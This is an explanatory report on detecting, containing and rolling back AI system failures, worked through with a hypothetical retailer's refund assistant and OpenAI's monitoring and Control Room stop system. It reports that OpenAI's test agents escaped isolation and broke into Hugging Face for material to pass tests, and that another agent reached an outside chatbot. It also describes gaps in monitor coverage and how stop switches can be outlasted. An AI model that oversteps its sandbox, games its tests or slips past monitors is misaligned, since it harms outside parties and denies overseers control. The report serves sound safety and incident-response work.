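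Microsoft's monitors have a smaller share of false alerts than the retailer's monitor, 11.0 per cent compared with 99 per cent. The retailer's 1 per cent false alarm rate measures something different, the share of good conversations that the monitor flags. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alert when more than 4 per cent of a service's calls fail within an hour. It judges one total an hour instead of thousands of separate conversations, so it has fewer chances to be wrong.

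For half of its alerts to be real, the retailer's monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 good conversations. OpenAI may have achieved a similarly low rate of false alerts for its own coding agents. According to the trade site IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of agent runs in five months, and about 1,000 of them, or fewer than 1 in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but gives little evidence about failures that both the employees and the monitor missed.

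**Two-stage review.** The retailer can also run a slower, more careful check on the alerts before staff read them. Suppose a larger model looks up the order, compares it with the refund rules, and confirms 90 per cent of the real alerts but only 2 per cent of the false ones. Staff then receive about 29 alerts a day, of which 8.6 are real, and can read them all in an hour. The larger model checks only 1 per cent of the conversations, so even if it costs 20 times as much per conversation as the first monitor, it adds only a fifth to the cost of monitoring.

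The drawback is that the retailer finds 8.6 wrongful refunds a day instead of 9.5. The calculation also assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If the first monitor raises false alarms because it misapplies the Christmas returns policy, and the larger model misapplies it too, most of those false alarms will reach the staff.

**Targeting.** The assistant pays a refund in about 5,010 conversations a day, and only these can contain a wrongful refund. If the retailer runs the monitor on these alone, it still gets 9.5 real alerts a day, but only 50 false ones. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of these conversations at random each day will find two wrongful refunds on average, compared with one every 10 days when sampling from all conversations.

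| Method | Conversations staff read each day | Wrongful refunds found each day | Share of those read that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of all conversations | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Random review of paid refunds | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Monitor on all conversations | 1,009 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Monitor on paid refunds | 60 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Two-stage review of all conversations | 29 | 8.6 | 30% |
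| Two-stage review of paid refunds | 10 | 8.6 | 90% |

Two-stage review of paid refunds is the best way to find this fault, but it requires the retailer to know where to look. Reviewing only paid refunds would miss bad advice, rude replies and promises of refunds that the assistant never paid, so reviewers should still spend some of their time on a random sample of all conversations.

Missed cases matter less when a failure repeats. A monitor that caught only half of the wrongful refunds would still find five on the first day, which is enough to reveal the fault. The retailer should therefore accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. But an agent might delete a database only once, so a company should accept many false alarms to avoid missing the deletion.

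The retailer also has to check whether the monitor catches 95 per cent of wrongful refunds. Reading the conversations it passed would take too long, because the 99,000 it passes each day contain only one wrongful refund every two days. Staff can instead write 200 conversations that contain wrongful refunds and run them through the monitor. If it catches 190, its true catch rate is probably between 91 and 98 per cent, at least for refunds like the ones they wrote.

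### User complaints

Customers see every reply, and they sometimes report failures that no one at the company has thought to measure. Their ratings, messages and calls give the company specific examples, which are useful to investigators because customers can often explain what they expected and what happened instead.

Customers who gain from an error rarely complain. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses ten refunds a day and wrongly pays ten others, and half of the refused customers write in. The retailer hears about five wrongful refusals a day and no wrongful payments. If it relied on complaints alone, it might conclude that the assistant was too strict and loosen the rules, which would increase the wrongful payments.

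One participant in the NIST workshops said that users would probably ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Some users may not know that they can report a problem, or may find it too much trouble.

In the summer of 2025, users noticed a decline in the quality of Anthropic's Claude models that the company's own tests had missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

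On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8 per cent at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or made obvious errors in code. At about the same time, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into chip instructions, causing some models to sometimes drop the most probable next word from their list of candidates.

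On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

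Anthropic checks new versions with standard tests and tries them on a small group first. It says the tests did not show the decline mainly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still reach the right final answer, and because the results varied too much by chance.

A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions shows the size of the second problem. Suppose the model normally answers 80 per cent correctly, but only 40 per cent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to those servers, the average score falls by 0.3 percentage points. Chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice. If 16 per cent of requests went there, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which would be easy to notice, provided the test is routed the same way as customers' requests.

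Users' reports were also hard to interpret. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it started investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. The three faults caused different symptoms on different systems, so together they looked like random deterioration.

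Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, the company announced in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and taken measures against each.

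Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also wants better tools for investigating feedback without giving up privacy. The continuous tests would probably have helped most, since the routing error existed only in live traffic.

The retailer faces the same choice between privacy and speed. It could remove names and card numbers, then let reviewers open only conversations that a customer has reported or a monitor has flagged. This rule is sensible, but it would prevent random review of ordinary conversations unless the retailer made an exception for a small sample. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can identify a person, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

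### Staff

Employees notice failures while doing other work. A warehouse worker may wonder why the shop has refunded 40 pairs of shoes as "wrong size" when only 25 have come back. A phone clerk may hear from several customers that "the chat" promised them a voucher that doesn't exist. Staff know what normal business looks like, so they can report something odd even if they can't say which rule it breaks.

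But they see only their own part of the business, and a company can easily overlook what they report. OpenAI's expert testers felt that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its metrics. At the retailer, the warehouse worker may not know that an AI system issues the refunds, or whom to tell about a problem. A single address for reporting anything strange about the assistant would cost almost nothing, but somebody has to read the messages.

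Human reports are also harder to send to the right team. In Microsoft's AI services, 14.3 per cent of the incidents that people reported had to move from one team to another, while 9.3 per cent of monitors' alerts first went to the wrong team. Alerts do better partly because they can name the service that failed. The difference is small enough that a company should not discourage staff from reporting.

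### Records kept by the systems acted upon

When the assistant pays a refund, the payment program records it, the bank records the transfer, and the warehouse later records whether the goods came back. Staff or a program can reconcile these records, as they would with an RPA bot's invoices.

Suppose six of the ten wrongful refunds each day are for goods that the customer was supposed to return but kept. If the retailer lists every such refund for which no parcel has arrived after 14 days, the list will include all six, along with refunds to some honest customers who were slow to mail their parcels. The other four refunds, perhaps for goods that customers falsely described as broken, required no return, so the retailer has no warehouse record to check them against.

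This check finds a large share of the errors without any AI, but it takes two weeks. By then, the assistant has paid 140 wrongful refunds. The check also cannot find bad advice, because advice doesn't produce a transaction.

The records may be hard to combine. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often spread over many systems, which makes it difficult to follow what an AI system did. The retailer can reduce the problem by putting the order number in every record of the conversation, the payment and the parcel. When employees use AI services through personal accounts, the company gets no such records.

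A company also needs these records to measure the damage. IT Brew reports on a survey of IT managers by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten said they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. The managers were judging their own ability, so both figures may be too high.

### Outsiders

Outsiders such as the developer, suppliers, banks, researchers and journalists can see patterns that cross company boundaries. A bank may notice that one card has received refunds from the same shop every week, and the manufacturer may ask why the shop has reported so many broken kettles. But outsiders usually cannot see the conversations or the refund rules, and their warnings may come late. The company responsible for an incident does not always promptly tell the people affected.

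An outsider who finds a fault may not know where to report it. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. They also thought that current efforts to collect incidents depended too much on news coverage. Small failures, such as ten wrongful refunds of £40, are unlikely to be covered.

A company can instead invite outsiders to examine its monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the researchers could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. They wrote a 61-page report for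 the company.

The public learned much less from the review. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and let the company remove sensitive information from it. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, but other companies cannot learn much from a summary, and readers cannot judge what is missing. The two organisations expect future evaluations to be more open.

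### Coverage and cost

In this exercise, METR estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of the internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger agents, those running on GPT-5.5 or better, was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) adds that this estimate is for agents that use the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for programs, and could be substantially too high or too low. For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2 per cent.

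A monitor can find failures only in the traffic it reads. If it catches 95 per cent of the failures in that traffic and reads 75 per cent of all traffic, it catches 71 per cent of all failures. If it reads 94 per cent, it catches 89 per cent. These figures assume that failures are equally common in the unread traffic, which may be wrong if that traffic comes from new or unusual projects.

The estimate describes the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the expansion to the incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and to early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new system covers all use of Astra, and all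 training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the expansion.

OpenAI said the monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, so monitoring adds about £20 to every £100 spent on running the monitored models. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost.

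The system reviews activity in stages. Classifiers and monitors of the models' reasoning pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can call in staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. That would be quick enough for the retailer's refunds but too slow for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

Suppose the retailer's assistant costs a penny per conversation to run, or £1,000 a day. If monitoring every conversation added 20 per cent to that, it would cost £200 a day. With a single monitor, staff would also spend 34 hours a day on the alerts, which would cost about £500 at £15 an hour. The retailer would pay about £700 a day to find £380 of wrongful refunds.

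Monitoring only the conversations that end in a refund would cost about £10 a day, plus a little more for the second check, and staff would need 20 minutes to read ten alerts. The retailer's costs may differ from OpenAI's, but monitoring would still be worthwhile unless they were many times higher. The retailer could spend some of the savings on a daily random sample, because the £10 covers only the search for wrongful refunds.

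## Deciding to intervene and stopping the system

A system that has triggered an alert keeps working until somebody intervenes. In the growth formula, the harm after detection depends on the time to decide and the time to stop, and companies can be slow at both. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of test and let the test continue.

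### Scoring severity

Companies score incidents to decide which ones need a quick response. Computer security teams often count the records an intruder reached, but Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical guidance is a very different risk from inaccurate trivia. If an assistant drops the decimal point from 1.5, a player in a quiz game loses a point, but a parent using a pharmacy's chat may give a baby 15 millilitres of medicine instead of 1.5.

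Microsoft therefore recommends that companies also consider the subject, the people affected and the potential for misuse. The Coalition for Secure AI adds the "blast radius", meaning how far a failure can spread, and the risk of trouble with regulators. The retailer could score its own failures like this:

| Failure | Cases a day | Worst likely harm in one case | Can staff undo it? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
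| Wrong colour in a product description | 500 | A customer returns a jumper | Yes | Low |
| Wrongful refund | 10 | The shop loses about £40 | Usually | Low |
| One customer sees another's address | 2 | A violent former partner finds someone | No | High |
| Advice to dry a wet kettle in the oven | 1 | Fire or electric shock | No | High |

If staff ranked these failures by the number of cases, the wrong colours would come first and the oven advice last.

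Scores have to change as an incident develops. Ten wrongful refunds a day are a minor problem if the number stays the same, but a serious one if a trick for getting them is spreading on a forum and the number doubles daily. Staff also have to choose a score before they know much. If a failure could injure someone or spread quickly, they should start with a high score and lower it when evidence justifies it. A more detailed scale may not help. Microsoft warns that extra categories make incidents harder to sort and confuse staff who haven't had enough training.

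### Who may stop the system, and when

In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out the work. The commander consults the legal team before taking the model offline, and the legal team is accountable for what the company tells outsiders.

The consultation could take hours at three in the morning. The retailer should let whoever is on duty take any step that is easy to reverse, and tell the lawyers afterwards. It can also let more people stop refunds than restart them. If a night-shift clerk stops refunds by mistake, other clerks have to process them by hand, which costs about £100 an hour.

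The retailer can work out in advance when such a pause is worthwhile. Checking a day's refunds by hand would cost about £2,500 (167 hours at £15). The original fault costs only £400 a day, so pausing all refunds would cost more than the fault, even if staff were certain that it was real. A trick that spreads on a forum is different. On its eighth day, it produces 1,280 wrongful refunds worth £51,200. If p is the probability that an alert about the trick is real, a day's pause is worthwhile when:

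p × £51,200 > £2,500, which gives p > 5 per cent (approximately)

The retailer should therefore pause refunds even if the alert is probably false. The calculation leaves out the annoyance to honest customers, but this annoyance would have to cost the retailer a lot to change the conclusion.

In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule for pausing agent activity. If its monitoring finds that an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which makes sense when waiting an hour to pause could be very damaging.

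The following month, OpenAI took much longer to act. An agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. According to the technology site CIOL, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after about 12 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. Nobody stopped the run until about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically. Whoever sets a trigger therefore has to specify who or what will act on it, or staff may assume the software already has.

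Staff will also miss a deadline if they look for the cause first. Microsoft recommends containing an incident before investigating it, and having at least one containment step that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

### Saving the evidence

Some containment steps destroy evidence. Restarting a server erases its working memory, and restoring last week's instructions may overwrite the faulty ones. The retailer should first copy the affected conversations, the documents the assistant retrieved, its instructions and settings, and the list of credentials it holds. A program prepared in advance may do this in only a few minutes.

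Whether they can spare those minutes depends on how quickly the failure does damage. At ten wrongful refunds a day, a ten-minute delay costs less than £3. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so its staff should have disconnected the system first. A good compromise is to freeze the system without erasing anything. In early July 2026, OpenAI took a compromised service offline but preserved its storage.

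Preserved files can also reveal that an incident is larger than it looked. Later that month, OpenAI kept copies of files its agents had left on another company's service. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among them, which led OpenAI to discover that its agents were behind the break-in.

### Containment from mildest to strongest

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early version of the containment toolkit. The paper is written for developers of the most capable AI models and focuses on catastrophes, but most of the tools also suit a shop. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures.

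In one of their scenarios, a developer lets customers make many more requests per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on a list, such as emergency services. It can exempt them quickly only because it prepared the list before the incident. It also contacts safety-critical customers who are not on the list to discuss other systems they could use.

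The retailer has seven main steps available. The times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Step | Time to take effect | What keeps running | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a topic | Minutes | Everything else | Honest customers with that problem |
| Slow the system | Minutes | Everything, including the fault, but more slowly | All customers who have to wait |
| Make it read-only | Minutes | Conversations and order searches | Customers who want a refund or a change |
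| Hand over to people | Hours | As much as staff can handle | Staff, and customers in the queue |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to minutes | Conversations, and any access that staff overlooked | Anyone using another program with the same credential |
| Restore the old model | Minutes to a day | The full service, with the old model's faults | Customers who rely on the new features |
| Shut down | Seconds to minutes | Only actions already under way elsewhere | All customers |

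If customers are copying a story about an empty parcel, a filter can block that topic and send their messages to a clerk. But a customer can get past a simple filter by writing that "the box had nothing in it". Microsoft treats such blocks as a measure for the first hour. Staff should extend them to related wordings over the next 24 hours, then fix the source of the problem over the following days or weeks.

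A company can also pause a single conversation or task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model because it failed in new ways during long tasks. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause one session and alert its user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. Pausing one session interrupts almost nobody else. However, the user may resume too readily because they want the work finished, much as people approve too many of an agent's requests.

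Slowing the system is useful when staff can't tell valid requests from wrongful ones. On the eighth day of the forum trick, customers request 5,000 valid refunds and 1,280 wrongful ones. If staff limit the assistant to 100 refunds an hour, it pays 2,400 that day, of which about 490 are wrongful. The retailer saves about £32,000, but about 3,100 honest customers have to wait.

A read-only assistant can still look up orders, but it cannot pay refunds or change addresses. This stops all the wrongful payments and leaves most of the service running. Staff have to change its instructions, or it may keep promising refunds that it can no longer pay. Read-only mode does not stop the assistant from giving dangerous advice or showing one customer another's address.

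Handing refunds to people works only if enough people are available. Five clerks who each check 30 refunds an hour can handle 1,200 in an eight-hour day. If 5,000 requests arrive daily, the queue grows by 3,800 a day. The retailer could give clerks only the riskiest refunds, or train other employees to help in an emergency.

Revoking credentials is more reliable than telling the assistant to stop, because the payment system then rejects the assistant's requests. But if the payment system does not check for revoked tokens, the assistant can keep using its last one until it expires. Staff also need a list of everything else that uses the credential, because if the returns desk shares it, for example, revoking it stops the returns desk too.

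Restoring the previous model helps only if the new one caused the fault. A trick shared on a forum, for example, may work equally well on both models. Staff can restore previous instructions within minutes, but restoring a model can take longer. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to bring back the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025.

Shutting down the whole assistant is the simplest step and the most disruptive. Staff would need more than 8,000 hours a day to spend five minutes on each of the 100,000 daily conversations, so most customers would get no help. Refunds already on their way to the bank may still go through unless staff cancel them separately.

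Staff should not work through these steps in order while a serious failure continues. For the oven advice, they should immediately block questions about wet appliances, and shut the assistant down if they cannot block them reliably. Making the assistant read-only would be milder but would not prevent the harm.

Companies also have reasons to avoid the stronger steps. O'Brien and colleagues mention lost income, reputational damage, legal claims, and losing customers to competitors that stay online. They recommend contracts that allow the developer to impose restrictions, so that customers know what to expect. These measures don't work for a model that people can download and run themselves, because the developer no longer controls access to it.

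### The case against stopping too much

Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that companies may suspend an entire AI system unnecessarily if staff can't tell which part has failed or how far the effects reach. The institute therefore assesses a system by its observability (how well staff can see what it is doing and why) and its controllability (how precisely they can limit it). A company tends to overreact when it can control a system but not observe it, and observability alone doesn't let it stop a failure.

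Suppose the retailer's assistant gives wrong answers about guarantees because one help page is out of date. If the retailer records which pages the assistant used for each reply, staff can find that page and remove it within minutes. Without those records, they might take the assistant offline for a day.

The argument is reasonable, but in the best-known cases staff made the opposite mistake. Knight Capital's staff let a faulty system run too long, and so did OpenAI's in June and September 2026. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because a company that unnecessarily stops a chatbot for an afternoon rarely makes the news. When a failure could be serious, staff should probably stop more of the system than necessary at first, then restore the healthy parts as they identify them. Better records make that restoration faster, so Microsoft's advice to contain first is compatible with the institute's.

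The institute also discusses using an AI system as an "incident judge" that works out the causes and extent of an incident and how to limit the damage. This could save time, but the judge might misread the incident. It would be safer to let the judge impose restrictions automatically but allow only people to lift them.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. They searched the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for material that would help them pass the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites METR's finding that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

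OpenAI's technical report provides most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in a cyber test. On-call staff investigate and advise that there is no need to stop the test. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it. |
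| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected. |
| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely. |
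| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using this family of models. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that staff had found. |

Other accounts differ slightly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but OpenAI's later report is probably more accurate. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) gives a duration of four and a half days, based on a report by Hugging Face. This figure may include preparations before 11 July, and Hugging Face later corrected it, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

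It is also unclear exactly when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the discovery "earlier this week", which means 13 July at the earliest if the week starts on Monday. However, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the attack ended two days after it was detected. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face must have detected it on 11 July. Either way, Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did.

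The most important mistake was the decision on 27 June. The agents were already using an internal service in ways nobody had intended and communicating through it. Staff recognised that the activity came from a test, which may have reassured them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how much the agents' communication mattered. They had contained the damage to one service, but agents that behaved the same way were running again two days later.

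Hugging Face's disclosure described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system, but OpenAI did not immediately recognise its own role and wrote to the company as a possible victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also informed law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, when it asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials and heard that two had already been replaced because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day.

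On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI described in August, staff would have paused the tests by 12:33 if the system had given the alert the highest priority and staff had followed the rule.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but staff had received a warning two weeks before the break-in and decided not to act on it. OpenAI's other plans more directly address how staff respond to warnings. The company wants to define which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

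Outside reviewers have not fully examined these decisions. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and the response after 19 July.

OpenAI also stopped work that had no direct part in the attack. It first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Later it paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run. OpenAI reports that the stronger security standards caused "great cost and delays". After the September incident it paused training of its most capable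 models again. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping AI models in its research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and CIOL describe how it works:

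1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test or a training run. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. The job's software registers with Control Room and receives a unique job identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
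4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and produces the output only if it does.
5. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room its identifier. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The job's own software can keep running after this, but it gets nothing more from the model. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research teams write many different programs and change them often. If each program had its own stop function, a mistake in one of them could leave a job running. There are far fewer versions of the inference software, so OpenAI has less to verify. It also searches continuously for engines that bypass the system.

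A stop can take up to 35 seconds. The research systems send so many requests that OpenAI caches permissions, letting an engine reuse a recent one for a short time. An engine that received permission just before the stop order may continue until that permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room is also fail-closed, so if it fails or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. OpenAI evidently prefers this to running agents it can't stop. At the time of the announcement, this protection covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the rest within days.

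The 35 seconds are counted from the stop order, so they do not include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do. In September, a faster switch would have saved almost no time if staff had still taken two and a half hours to use it. If the monitor had triggered the stop automatically, the run could have ended in under 13 minutes. Monitors can now trigger stops for some alerts, which may be more valuable than the switch. OpenAI has not disclosed how many jobs the system has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

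If 700 agents each take one action every five seconds, they can take 4,900 more actions in the 35 seconds before the last one stops. A deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS would be over by then. Control Room also cannot undo what agents have already done. It cannot recover data that an agent has copied, or stop a program that the agent has started on another company's computer.

The system covers only research. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its other public services on separate, more centralised systems, which already have ways to take a model offline. The 35-second limit is OpenAI's own claim, and the company has not published an independent test of Control Room's speed or an assessment showing that agents can't bypass it. The design is still sensible, and a company with its own agents could copy it for its payment or database systems.

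### Drills

Microsoft recommends that companies hold at least one tabletop exercise a year in which staff talk through an imagined AI incident. The exercise can reveal that two managers each expect the other to order the stop, but it doesn't show whether the off switch works.

Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which a company orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough, because the agent may continue if its harness (the software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools) still lets it use its tools.

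The retailer could run this drill on a copy of its assistant connected to a test payment system. Staff start a hundred refund conversations and order a stop halfway through. They then search the payment system's records for any refund made after the order, check whether the old credentials still work, and look for jobs that are still queued or scheduled. They also measure the time from the alert to the last refund, so that the result includes the time taken to decide. To make the drill realistic, the manager should sometimes start it at night without warning.

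A few successful drills are only weak evidence that the stop is reliable. If the retailer holds one every month for a year and all 12 succeed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the stop's failure rate is still about 22 per cent, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05. An automatic test every night for a year, without a failure, would reduce the bound to about 0.8 per cent. However, it would test only the switch, not the person who has to use it, so the retailer needs both drills and automatic tests.

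Companies should also test agents together. Agents that work as a team can pass tasks to each other, so one may continue a job after another has stopped. Even when agents don't cooperate, it is harder to stop all of them if there are many. If a stop order reaches each of 1,200 agents with 99.9 per cent reliability, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them stop is about 30 per cent (0.999^1,200). On average, about one agent would still be running, and staff would have to search for it, as OpenAI's staff had to find the model version they shut down on 29 July.

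## Repairing the system and returning it to service

Once the retailer switches refunds off, the losses stop growing, but it has already paid 120 wrongful refunds and the assistant still has its fault. Staff have to correct those refunds, repair the fault, and check the repair before they let the assistant pay customers again.

### Three kinds of rollback

The simplest repair is to restore an earlier version of the model or its instructions, but this changes only what the system does next. It was enough to end the flattery in GPT-4o, because the fault was in the chatbot's wording. At the retailer, restoring last month's model might prevent the next wrongful refund, but it would not recover the £4,800 the shop has already paid.

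Staff can also restore an agent's saved state, which is the information it keeps while it works, such as its conversation, its files and a list of the steps it has finished. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems that can do this. Some restore only the agent's own records, some its project files, and some a whole machine with its running programs. None of them undoes what the agent did in the outside world, such as making a payment or emailing a customer. The paper also found that restoring a saved state can invalidate security decisions made after it was saved. For example, an agent might remove malicious code from a program and record that the program passed a scan. Restoring the earlier state could then bring back the infected files while leaving the passing result in place.

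Some agents also write notes to themselves. Suppose the retailer's assistant has written "leaking kettles always qualify for a refund" in its memory and reads this note before every conversation. If staff restore the old model but leave the note, the old model may make the same mistake. Staff also have to find anything based on the note, such as a summary that another agent copied from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair such copies. The retailer could instead restore the whole memory to its condition before the fault began. This is safer if staff know when that was, but the assistant loses every useful note it has written since.

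The third kind of rollback reverses the system's effects in the world. These effects often cannot be literally undone, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), because the agent does not own the bank account or inbox it has changed. The survey reports that only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any rollback mechanism.

### Reversing the wrongful refunds

A compensating transaction is one or more new actions that offset the effects of earlier ones. For example, a shop that has charged a customer twice refunds one of the charges. Both charges and the refund remain in the records.

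Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns against simply restoring the original data, because this can overwrite other people's changes. If the retailer restored its order database to the day before the fault began, it would erase 12 days of real orders along with its records of the wrongful refunds, and the customers would still have the money.

Staff therefore begin by listing the wrongful refunds. The assistant paid about 60,000 refunds in the 12 days, too many to read. If staff run the earlier monitor on them, it raises about 700 alerts, which include 114 of the 120 wrongful refunds. Reading the alerts takes about 24 hours of work.

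They then sort the list by what they can still do about each entry. Suppose the bank has not yet sent the last day's refunds, and 40 of the customers who kept their goods agree to return them or repay the money.

| Type of wrongful refund | Number | What staff do | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent to the bank | 10 | Cancel the payment | £400 | £0 |
| Customer kept goods that should have come back | 62 | Ask for the goods or the money | £1,600 | £880 |
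| Customer falsely said the goods were broken | 42 | Write the money off, because they cannot prove the claim was false | £0 | £1,680 |
| Missed by the monitor | 6 | Nothing | £0 | £240 |
| Total | 120 | | £2,000 | £2,800 |

A manager should decide whether to ask the 62 customers to return their refunds. Some of them may have described their problem honestly and believed the assistant when it approved the refund. The shop may lose more in goodwill than the £1,600 it would recover, and its lawyers may advise that it has to honour the assistant's promise. Microsoft likewise recommends involving a person when a decision has a high impact or is hard to automate.

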